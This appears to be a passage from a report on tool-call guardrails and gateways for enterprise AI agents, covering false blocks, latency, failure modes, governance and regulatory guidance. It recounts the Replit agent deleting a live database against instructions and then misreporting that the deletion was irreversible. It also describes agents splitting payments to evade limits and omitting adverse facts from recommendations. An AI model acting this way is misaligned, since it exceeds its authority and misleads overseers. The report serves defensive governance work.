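The 0.5% rate also counts only scenarios that ended in failure, so it leaves out those where the guardrails wrongly refused a call but the agent recovered. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compares two checks and separates temporary blocks, which would only delay the sales agent's report, from lasting ones, which would stop it from arriving. Tool-Guard blocked at least one call in 2.6% of harmless conversations, but never permanently refused a call that the user had authorised. PG-CHECKLIST blocked a call in 24.7% of harmless conversations. In 101 conversations (8.1%), it permanently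 refused an authorised call, and the agent failed in 100 of those.

Checks seem particularly likely to make mistakes with powerful tools. *StepGuard* (2026) examined 307 cases in which its trained check wrongly flagged something as unsafe. In 43.6% of them, the agent was using a sensitive tool for a legitimate purpose. In another 25.7%, the agent had met something suspicious but handled it safely. Companies are most likely to want checks on tools that send money or delete data, so false blocks may be concentrated on those tools.

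After a check correctly refuses a call, the agent can abandon the rest of its task, including legitimate work. In tests of *AgentGuard* (2026), a check for coding agents, reviewers found 129 cases in which the check prevented an abnormal action. In 29 of these, the agent also left some harmless work unfinished. In another 26 cases, the agent left harmless work unfinished without any gain in safety.

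The effect on task completion can also depend on the harness. *SkillGuard* (2026) reports a 6.5% drop in completed harmless tasks under a check that refuses anything not explicitly permitted. The drop came entirely from agents running in Codex, while results in Claude Code and Gemini CLI didn't change.

### What the experiments count

"Success" means something different in each of the main experiments, so their percentages can't be ranked against one another.

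| Experiment | What counts as preventing harm | What counts as finished work |
|---|---|---|
| Sankar and colleagues, τ²-bench | A call that LEANGUARD's rules forbid doesn't run | The database ends in the right state |
| Reddy and colleagues | The gate blocks a change that the correct solution avoids | The database ends in the right state |
| Zheng and colleagues, 190 sessions | The agent goes back to following the rule | The check doesn't wrongly interfere |
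| Zheng and colleagues, 361 tasks | The agent's workspace contains no unsafe result | Not reported |
| Naik and colleagues | Not measured separately | The agent gives a correct answer and makes the right calls |

The 190-session test may understate how much harm a check prevents. The researchers counted a failure if ActPlane blocked a forbidden action but the agent didn't then follow the rule, even though the block itself may have prevented the damage. Conversely, a τ²-bench task can end with the database in the correct state even if the agent broke a rule, for example by changing an order without asking the customer first.

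These experiments used prepared tasks, and in τ²-bench a model played the customer. None measured a check during a company's ordinary operations. The EY survey comes closer, but its self-reported answers show only a correlation. A better field study would compare similar agents with and without a check over several months. It would count harmful actions that took effect, calls staff later said the check should have allowed, and tasks agents abandoned after a refusal.

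A company could start with a gateway's log-only mode, but this can't show how much work the agent would still finish if calls were refused. Ray (2026) explains in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a fixed set of recorded calls can be used to calculate the best trade-off between false blocks and missed violations, but may no longer predict the results once the check starts refusing calls, because the agent then makes different ones. The sales agent sent its email, so the log can't show whether, if refused, it would have asked the employee for the right address, tried another tool or given up.

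## How much delay does checking add?

A check delays even the calls it allows. The sales agent's email has to wait while the request travels to the gateway and the rule about recipients runs, and sometimes while a model or a person reviews it. A rule usually takes less than a millisecond, while a person can take hours. If the call is refused, the agent needs more time to try something else.

Most published timings come from people who measured their own systems in simple test conditions. These timings show which delays are large, but a company would have to time its own set-up to get exact figures.

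### The network hop

Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, timed a gateway that they run at PayPal. It carries requests to language models instead of tool calls, but it does similar work, such as identifying the caller, attaching a credential and forwarding the request. They replaced the model provider with a program that always took 110 ms to answer, then subtracted that time from the total. At about 2,260 requests a second, the gateway added a median of 4 ms, and at least 10 or 11 ms for the slowest 1% of requests. The results were almost the same at half the load.

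These conditions were favourable because the program that generated the requests ran in the same cluster of machines as the gateway, and every simulated user shared one credential, which let the gateway reuse a stored login. A gateway that is further away or applies more policies would probably add more delay.

*Cartograph* (2026) reports a similar delay, about 5 ms, for a gateway to tool servers. This figure comes from only ten trials, in which the programs communicated locally, without a network. The delay was 0.8% of the total call time because each call also spent about 650 ms starting the tool server and connecting to it. If the server had already been running, the same 5 ms would have been a much larger share. A vendor's percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the total call time.

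A gateway can affect an agent's speed much more through the list of tools it presents than through its checks. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from ActPlane's designers) compared seven gateways built by others. Four gave the model every tool at once, and three let it search for the tools it needed. With GPT-5.4 and no irrelevant tools, tasks took an average of 20.8 seconds with the full list and 30.1 seconds with searching. After the researchers added 1,500 irrelevant tools, the full list was slower, at 64.1 seconds against 38.7, because the model had to process all of it at every turn. These times are for whole tasks, so they don't isolate the delay from checking a call.

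### Rules and records

*Agent Control Protocol* (2026) reports that evaluating a fixed rule takes between 78 and 832 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) when the information the rule needs is already in memory. A stateful rule may have to fetch the session's history from a database, which the paper estimates takes 0.1 to 5 ms, depending on the database. The lookup can take hundreds or thousands of times as long as evaluating the rule.

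In Son's kernel gateway, five layers of rules and a log entry took 11.3 microseconds (millionths of a second) on harmless calls. Searching the arguments for suspicious text took about two-thirds of that time.

Checks inside the agent's own process are also quick. In *Autonomous Topology Mutation*, Sidik, Levi and Kimhi (2026) tested such checks with a simulated model, running them 10,000 times in each of several conditions. Across conditions, the average delay ranged from 0.11 to 0.26 ms and the 99th percentile from 0.23 to 0.40 ms. These checks repair failed tool calls and remove sensitive text from the agent's memory, so they are only a rough guide to how much delay an allow-or-deny rule would add.

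Logging a verdict can take longer than the check itself. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) reports a median delay of 4.1 ms when the system waits for each log entry to be written to permanent storage, with the slowest 1% taking at least 11.6 ms. Holding entries in memory before writing them to storage reduced the delay to less than 0.01 ms, but a crash could then erase the latest entries.

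Zheng and colleagues measured how much ActPlane, the kernel-level system, slowed whole workloads. Replaying 68 of an agent's tool actions took 1.9% longer with 32 rules loaded. Compiling the Linux kernel, a much heavier job for the operating system, took 6.5% longer with 32 rules and up to 8.4% longer with 100. Each file the build opens adds to the delay, because 100 rules raised the time to open a file from 0.58 to 13.4 microseconds. No rule fired in any of these runs, so the figures exclude the time needed to refuse an action and explain why. The measured delay is still tiny compared with a model's turn, which Zheng and colleagues put at 2 to 10 seconds.

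### Model judges

A judge is slower because a model has to read the call, and often the conversation too, before it answers. The table compares times from Son, *Persona Guardrail* (2026), *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) and *NEXUS* (2026). Each paper presents its own check, so none is a fully independent test, although three rows give times for somebody else's model.

| Judge | Time per decision | Test conditions | Who measured it |
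|---|---|---|---|
| *Persona Guardrail* | Median 19–25 ms; slowest 1% at least 77–104 ms | One accelerator chip, 5–50 requests a second, network time left out | Its designers |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.15 s | One graphics processor | Designers of *SAFETY SENTRY* |
| Son's judge | 0.33–0.56 s | Desktop processor, three different models | Its designer |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.85–1.14 s | The same desktop processor | Son |
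| GPT-4o | About 1.2 s | 200 test cases | Designers of *NEXUS* |
| *SAFETY SENTRY* | 1.57 s | One graphics processor | Its designers |

Hardware explains much of the range. Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, took roughly six to eight times as long on Son's desktop processor as on the graphics processor, though the prompts differed too. The length of the answer also matters. *Persona Guardrail* produces a single token (the unit of text a model writes) to allow or block, while *SAFETY SENTRY* writes 78 tokens on average, including its reason. Its checks added about 42% to each of the agent's 3.75-second steps.

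Designs that call a model several times are slower still. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares guardrails for simulated robots. Guardrails that used only rules took almost no time per task attempt, a single small judge model took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and designs with more elaborate model reasoning took 7.6 to 22.8 seconds.

A company can avoid most of this delay by sending only doubtful calls to the judge. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a judge call takes 1.2 seconds, but fast deterministic checks settle all but 3.1% of decisions before they reach the judge. The judge adds an average of 0.073 seconds to a session with two decisions, compared with 2.4 seconds if it reviewed both.

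A faster check is worth using only if it is reasonably accurate. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* suggests a similar split, in which a small language model screens low-risk calls and a larger one reviews high-risk calls. But in the paper's tests, small models of this type intercepted almost nothing, so the low-risk calls would go through practically unchecked. The trade-off is milder in *NEXUS*. Its monitor takes a median of 0.2 ms on one processor core, thousands of times faster than GPT-4o, but scores 0.88 against GPT-4o's 0.96 on a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms.

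### Human approval and the total delay

A simple formula shows how these costs add up when an agent makes *n* calls one after another:

added time = *n*(*h* + *r* + *jJ* + *aA*)

Here *h* is the time for the network hop and *r* is the time for the rule check. A share *j* of the calls goes to a judge that takes time *J*, and a share *a* goes to a person who takes time *A*. The values below are assumptions, but the software times are set close to the measurements above. The agent makes 50 calls.

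| Cost | Assumed value | Added over 50 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Network hop | 5 ms on every call | 0.25 s |
| Rule check | 0.25 ms on every call | 0.01 s |
| Model judge | 2 s on 10% of calls | 10 s |
| Human approval | 120 s on 2% of calls | 120 s |
| **Total** | | **About 130 s** |

The single human approval accounts for 92% of the delay. Removing the network hop would save a quarter of a second, and running a judge on every call would raise the total to about 220 seconds.

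If each call takes one model turn of 2 to 10 seconds, the agent needs 100 to 500 seconds for its own work. The automatic checks would add 2% to 10% to that time. Together with the approval, they would add 26% to 130%.

The two-minute approval time is the least certain figure, because these studies timed software, not reviewers. If the only person who can approve the call is in an hour-long meeting, the task takes an hour longer. An organisation that wants faster agents therefore has more to gain from needing fewer approvals or getting quicker answers than from a faster gateway.

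A slower judge could reduce the total delay by explaining its verdicts. *SAFETY SENTRY* takes 1.42 seconds longer per decision than Llama Guard 3, which gives no reason for its verdict, so the reviewer has to work out what is wrong. Over the five judged calls in this example, this adds about 7 seconds. The slower judge would save time overall if its explanation shortened the two-minute review by more than that.

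### Retries after a refusal

The formula leaves out the time an agent spends recovering from a refusal. The agent needs at least one more model turn to read the rejection and choose another action. Suppose the check refuses two of the 50 calls, and the agent takes two extra 5-second turns after each refusal. That adds 20 seconds, twice the delay the judge adds.

Recovery could take longer than this. Zheng and colleagues allowed up to five more steps in their tests, which would take 10 to 50 seconds by their estimate of the time per turn. Explaining a refusal may shorten recovery by helping the agent avoid further refusals, as it did in Sankar and colleagues' tests. When the refusal is a false block, all of this time is wasted, and somebody may have to finish the work by hand.

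### Waiting in a queue

The calculation also assumes the checker is available as soon as a call arrives. Rule-based checks rarely make calls queue. PayPal's gateway handled more than 2,200 requests a second on two small machines without slowing down, although Sasidharan and colleagues didn't test it near its limit.

A model judge reaches its limit much sooner. Son's gateway can judge only one call at a time, at 358 ms each with its default model, so it handles about 2.8 calls a second. If ten agents each send a call at the same moment, the last call waits about 3.6 seconds for a decision. Twenty agents each trying to make a call every five seconds would send four calls a second, more than the gateway can handle, so they would slow one another down. The gateway judges calls in order of arrival, so a busy agent doing unimportant work can delay another agent's urgent call.

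Delay can also weaken protection. A judge that takes 1.2 seconds would miss Copilot Studio's one-second deadline, and under the default setting its refusals would come too late to stop the tool calls.

### Failing closed or failing open

An organisation also has to decide what happens to calls when the check stops working. If the check fails closed, agents can't act until somebody repairs it. If it fails open, agents carry on without protection, and anyone who can crash or overload the check can bypass it.

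Son's gateway fails closed, so every tool call stops if the judge's model is unavailable. PayPal's gateway fails open or closed depending on which part fails.

| What fails | What PayPal's gateway does |
|---|---|
| The service that verifies callers and applies policies | Rejects requests |
| The check for sensitive data | Doesn't send the request |
| A spending rule | Rejects the request, or only logs the error if the rule is still on trial |
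| An update to the policies | Keeps using the last version that worked |
| The service that collects metrics | Lets requests continue |

Sasidharan and colleagues argue that a rule offers no real protection if it silently stops applying during an outage, whereas a fault in monitoring shouldn't stop anyone's work. Most organisations could probably make the same distinction. This distinction assumes that some other record survives, because an agent nobody can monitor is also a risk.

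A company might decide by tool which calls to allow during an outage, refusing outgoing email but letting the agent read files. This can undermine rules that depend on what the agent did earlier in the session. If the sales agent reads the customer table while the check is down, the read will be missing from the session's record, and a rule against sending customer data outside the company may later fail to block an email containing that data. After an outage, the check would have to treat the history of any affected session as incomplete.

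If the check fails closed, agents can't act while it is down. At 99.9% availability, that would be almost nine hours a year. At 99.999%, the availability PayPal reports for its gateway by its own measure, it would be about five minutes.

### One gateway for every agent

A shared gateway makes these failures more serious because they affect many agents at once. More than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business uses depend on the gateway that Sasidharan and colleagues describe. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a separate PayPal service that provides a single interface to more than 100 tool servers and 2,000 tools. If such a service fails closed, every agent that needs those tools has to wait, even if its task isn't risky. A broken hook on one developer's laptop would affect only that developer's agent.

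Running several copies of the gateway protects against the loss of a machine. PayPal runs copies in more than one region and starts new ones before shutting down old ones. But copies don't help if they all receive the same faulty rule. PayPal therefore first runs new spending limits in log-only mode, so that a mistake doesn't cut off AI tools across the company.

The gateway is also an attractive target. PayPal's gateway can obtain credentials for every model provider the company uses, and Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that centralising access concentrates risk. An attacker who took over a similar gateway for tools might be able to change its rules and use its credentials on every system behind it. Such a gateway needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive of those systems.

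## What must an organisation still decide for itself?

Someone in the company has to decide who belongs to the leadership team and answer for that decision. A gateway can hold every email the sales agent tries to send, but it can't make that decision, so checks can only partly make up for immature governance. The consultancy Bain prefers rules enforced by the platform to policy documents, but it also wants three things that a check doesn't provide: a central register of agents, a person accountable for each agent's actions, and a continuing discussion between the chief executive and the board about how much risk to accept.

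### What a check takes for granted

A company needs a list of its agents and tools to know what the check should apply to. Without one, it will route the agents it knows about through the gateway and miss the others. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, recommends that organisations keep a trusted registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and deny access to any that aren't on it. A company that starts denying access before its list is reasonably complete will probably block agents that somebody depends on.

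Each agent also needs an owner, because permissions that made sense at launch can become excessive. In a hypothetical scenario from the joint guidance, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews it only at launch. An attacker later takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took the actions. A check would have enforced whatever permissions the company had left in place, but an owner might have noticed that the agent no longer needed them all.

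Several people may have to share this responsibility. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how PwC Singapore divides it for a system that drafts internal reports. One person is accountable for whether the use is appropriate, and a risk team advises on access and controls. The developers handle guardrails and monitoring, and the employees who use the drafts must review them.

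Some rules depend on the identity of both the agent and the person it serves. The joint guidance describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write to any part of the file system. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. A check that identified only the agent would also allow the deletion, but one that identified the requester could refuse it. IMDA recommends that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. It also acknowledges that current login systems don't work well for agents that serve several users or start other agents.

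Somebody also needs the authority to write and change the rules. The gateway's administrator could add the chief executive's assistant to the leadership list in a minute, but may not be entitled to decide who sees the sales figures. If nobody clearly has that authority, the administrator ends up deciding or the list goes out of date. The joint guidance warns that an outdated list can give agents access they shouldn't have. Deloitte's *Governing Agentic AI Through an Agent Action Enforcement Layer* proposes a check that records, with each permission, the version of the policy that allowed it. An investigator could then find out which rule applied on a given day, but not whether the person who wrote it had the authority to.

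Approval rules need people who are available and know enough to judge a request. IMDA recommends denying an action when its approvers are unreachable, so a company that requires approval for outside emails but appoints no approver has effectively banned them. If an approver lacks time or expertise, the log will show a human decision even if nobody properly considered the request. IMDA suggests tracking how quickly reviewers respond and how often they reject or change an action. A low rejection rate may indicate rubber-stamping, but it could also mean that the agent makes few mistakes.

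How the software presents a request can help. IMDA describes Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, which explains complex shell commands in plain language before asking a developer to approve them. It can remember an approval within the same project, but can ask again if a similar command looks riskier, for instance if a command that normally downloads documentation would also write an unexpected file.

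Finally, somebody has to read the records. The joint guidance notes that agents' logs can be long and repetitive, and recommends prioritising high-risk incidents, including those where a guardrail triggered or a reviewer refused an action. If nobody reads the logs, mistaken rules can keep blocking legitimate work until employees find a way around the check. A log-only trial is also of little use if nobody examines the results.

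### Can the check come first?

The joint guidance calls governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites". Taken literally, this means a company without them shouldn't be using agents yet. But many companies already use agents, and those that don't switch them off have to choose between imposing some limits now and waiting until the rest of their governance is ready.

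A few hard limits need very little governance. To stop every agent from deleting a production database, a company needs a list of the calls that delete databases, a check on the routes agents could use to make those calls, someone with the authority to impose the ban, and a contact for employees whose work the ban interrupts. It doesn't need to know what each agent is for or whom it serves, because the ban applies to all of them.

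Bain gives an example of the kind of accident such a limit could prevent. In 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database during a code freeze, against repeated instructions, and then wrongly told the developer that the deletion couldn't be rolled back.

The company can then use the check's records to work out what to govern next. MoonPay, a payments company that converts between ordinary money and digital assets for more than 30 million customers, used a gateway partly for this purpose. Its account, in the Agentic AI Foundation's *AI Governance in Regulated Industry* (September 2026), is partly a sales document, because MoonPay wrote it with Speakeasy, which supplied the gateway and belongs to the foundation.

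MoonPay's security team had started with browser controls. Employees then connected AI assistants directly to email, calendars and messaging systems through MCP, and the browser controls couldn't detect these connections. The team had approved the assistants, but it had no reliable list of the MCP servers employees were using and no record of what agents did through them.

MoonPay tested Speakeasy's gateway for 30 days with its own agents, against criteria it had set in advance. The gateway had to work with several AI tools and detect personal, payment-card and health data. It also had to enforce rules on MCP connections, use the company's existing login system and produce records the security team could export. MoonPay then deployed it across the company. According to the account, the deployment has covered more than 200 MCP servers, 60,000 agent sessions and 5,000 connections.

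These figures measure how widely MoonPay uses the gateway, but not how many harmful calls it stopped or how much legitimate work it blocked. The gateway blocks unapproved MCP servers by default, though MoonPay planned to add more policies for detecting and responding to problems. The account is therefore better evidence that a gateway can help a company find out what its agents are doing than that it prevents harm.

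Although MoonPay had no inventory, its governance already included a security team, a central login system with staff roles, and software for investigating security records. The gateway could base its permissions on those roles. A company where half the staff share an administrator account would get much less from the same product, because the gateway would apply permissions that were already wrong.

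### Compliant actions with a non-compliant result

Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* argues that companies mostly govern the systems around their agents by controlling credentials, logging tool calls and sending risky actions to a person. According to Forrester, these controls were designed for software that follows instructions, but an agent reasons as it works and can combine permitted actions into a result that breaks the policy.

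Forrester proposes five tests of whether a company's controls would catch this. The last column of the table suggests a possible remedy for each.

| What the policy or user wants | What the agent does | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| No payment above $1,000 | It receives a request to pay $5,000 and makes five transfers of $1,000 | A limit on the total paid for each invoice |
| Access to individual customer records for support work | It reads 200 records and compiles them into a database | A limit on the number of records read in a session or a day |
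| No more than one message to a customer per day | Five agents, each within its own limit, contact the same customer | A count for each customer that covers all five agents |
| A manager's approval for the choice of supplier | It lists the supplier's advantages but leaves out a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit | An approval form that takes these facts from the company's own records |
| The cheapest compliant cloud provider | It recommends a provider that costs 40% more but is faster to deploy | A person or model that compares the recommendation with the request |

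A stateful rule can add up payments, records or messages without interpreting the agent's reasoning, so Forrester seems too pessimistic in saying that the first three of these cases remain unsolved. Forrester itself describes a product that allows only one payment per invoice, however many processes the agent starts.

These rules still depend on decisions the software can't make. Someone has to recognise that the $1,000 limit was meant to apply to a whole purchase, not each transfer. The organisation has to choose a limit on how many customer records an agent can read, and a support agent might legitimately read 200 on a busy day. If only one of the five agents may contact the customer, the product teams have to agree whose message matters most.

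The last two tests are harder because the problem is in what the agent tells a person, and the agent needn't make any call that a rule would forbid. The approval form would help only if the company knew in advance which facts the manager needed. Another model could compare the recommendation with the request, but its comparison could be wrong.

Some designs check the agent's plan to catch bad combinations earlier. In Deloitte's proposal, the sales agent would first submit a plan to query the sales table, write a summary and email it to the leadership team. The check would examine each step in the context of the whole plan, then issue a short-lived token for each approved action. A gateway would refuse any call that didn't match a token. If the payments agent had included all five transfers in its plan, the check could have examined them together.

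Forrester notes that approving an agent's plan in advance works only if the agent sticks to the plan afterwards, and that agents' plans are difficult to convert into a standard form. Some vendors therefore have their own platform make the plan and leave the agent only to carry out the steps. Forrester objects that this removes the planning ability that made the agent worth buying. With an agent from another company, the customer may not be able to see the plan, and has to rely on the vendor's claims about how the agent behaves.

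Forrester still recommends controls on credentials, combined with checks on plans or behaviour where possible, and advises companies not to wait for one product that does everything. Its objection is therefore to treating tool-call checks as the whole of governance, and a company can accept that and still start with a few hard limits.

### Introducing a check in stages

A company with little governance could introduce a check in four stages, making the decisions for each stage when it gets there. The table applies this to the sales agent.

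| Stage | What the check does | What the company has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Record | It logs each call and the verdict it would have given, but blocks nothing | Who owns each agent in the log, and who reads the log |
| Block a short list | It refuses to let the agent delete the sales database | Which actions no agent may take, and who can grant an exception |
| Require approval | It holds emails to outside addresses until a person answers | Who approves them, how quickly, and what happens if nobody answers |
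| Add stateful rules | It refuses outside emails once the agent has read customer records | Which data is sensitive, and who corrects false blocks |

AWS and MoonPay both recommend starting in log-only mode. This is good advice for a rule about email recipients, but less so for a rule against deleting a production database, because the check would record the deletion and let it happen. If a company already knows it never wants an agent to take a particular action, it can block that action from the first day and log everything else.

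To decide which actions belong in which stage, the company has to sort them by risk. IMDA describes how Dayos, which sells software for automating office work, did this for its own IT support agent. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The scores produced three tiers:

- About 60% of requests, such as password resets, had low severity and were fully reversible. The agent handles them with the user's confirmation, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
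- About 30%, such as failed connections between systems, were riskier. The agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it.
- About 10%, including security changes and new software releases, were too risky for the agent to handle at all.

The method is sensible, but it depends on people's judgment. For example, Dayos puts requests for access in the first tier because it considers them reversible. But someone who was given access by mistake will still know whatever they read before the company withdrew it.

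The pharmaceutical company MSD also makes enforcement a condition for giving agents more independence. According to IMDA, MSD sorts agents into five levels and is building a check into its AI gateway before it enables the higher ones. By default, it restricts agents that come with other companies' software to that software. MSD also reviews agents at the middle and higher levels before deployment, so the check adds to its other governance.

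The consultancies Deloitte and Bain give different starting points because Deloitte is describing where to put checks and Bain where to use agents. Deloitte says many companies begin with valuable workflows in which agents use sensitive data or systems, while Bain recommends starting with reversible actions whose failure wouldn't cause severe harm. A company could follow both by giving new agents only low-risk work and starting its checks with the tool calls of the riskiest agents it already has.

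The stages should also be reversible. The joint guidance recommends evaluating agents continuously to decide when to give them more access and when to take some away after a failure. Bain adds that a company has to test its means of stopping an agent, because it can't rely on one it hasn't tested. Somebody therefore needs the authority to stop the sales agent on the day before a board meeting, even if that makes the report late.

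### Official advice and law

Government bodies have published detailed advice about agents, and checking tool calls could help organisations carry out much of it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) released the joint guidance on 1 May 2026, and IMDA published the current version of its framework later that month. The table compares their recommendations on tool permissions, human approval and logs.

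| Subject | The six cyber agencies | IMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions | Give agents the minimum access they need, restrict them to approved tools and versions, and use a central service to verify their authority for each request | Give agents the minimum access they need, and enforce limits through access controls instead of instructions to the model |
| Human approval | The system's designers or operators decide when approval is necessary, not the agent | Require approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions |
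| Logs | Record tool use in a form people can read, and don't let agents alter the logs | Make every action traceable, and set alerts for events such as attempts at unauthorised access |
| When the situation is uncertain or approval fails | The agent stops and refers the matter to a person | The system denies the action by default |

The two documents agree on most points, but neither settles what a particular company should do. IMDA lists sending communications and making payments as examples of irreversible actions. If the company therefore required approval for every email, an employee would have to approve each sales report, and would probably soon stop reading them. The company has to decide whether a message to the leadership team is risky enough to require approval.

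The cyber agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, the sales agent wouldn't qualify as long as it can query the customer table. A check that stopped it from emailing those records would reduce the risk, but the task would still involve sensitive data. In a follow-up on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended logs of actions and outcomes, alerts for unauthorised behaviour and a way to stop agents.

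For more detail, the joint guidance refers readers to a network security model from NIST, the US standards institute, in which systems verify every request, including those from inside the network. It also refers them to lists of common risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. But it warns that existing lists, including OWASP's 2025 list for language models, concentrate on weaknesses in the models and may miss attacks specific to agents. A company that uses such a list still has to consider what its own agents can do.

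All of this is advisory. The joint guidance states that it is general material and not legal advice, and MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, describes the framework as guidance for organisations. A company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring the joint guidance or the framework, although a regulator or court might ask why it did.

Laws that predate agents still apply to what agents do. Deloitte gives the EU's data protection regulation and the US law on health information as examples of rules that a check could enforce. If the sales agent sends a customer's personal data to the wrong company, the organisation cannot defend itself by saying that software chose the recipient. The joint guidance advises organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risks.

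The EU's AI Act is also binding law. It requires automatic logs and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment. These duties take effect in phases, so a company has to find out which ones apply to its agents and from what date. An agent that only emails sales totals to the leadership team probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but one that ranks job applicants may well be, even if both use the same gateway.
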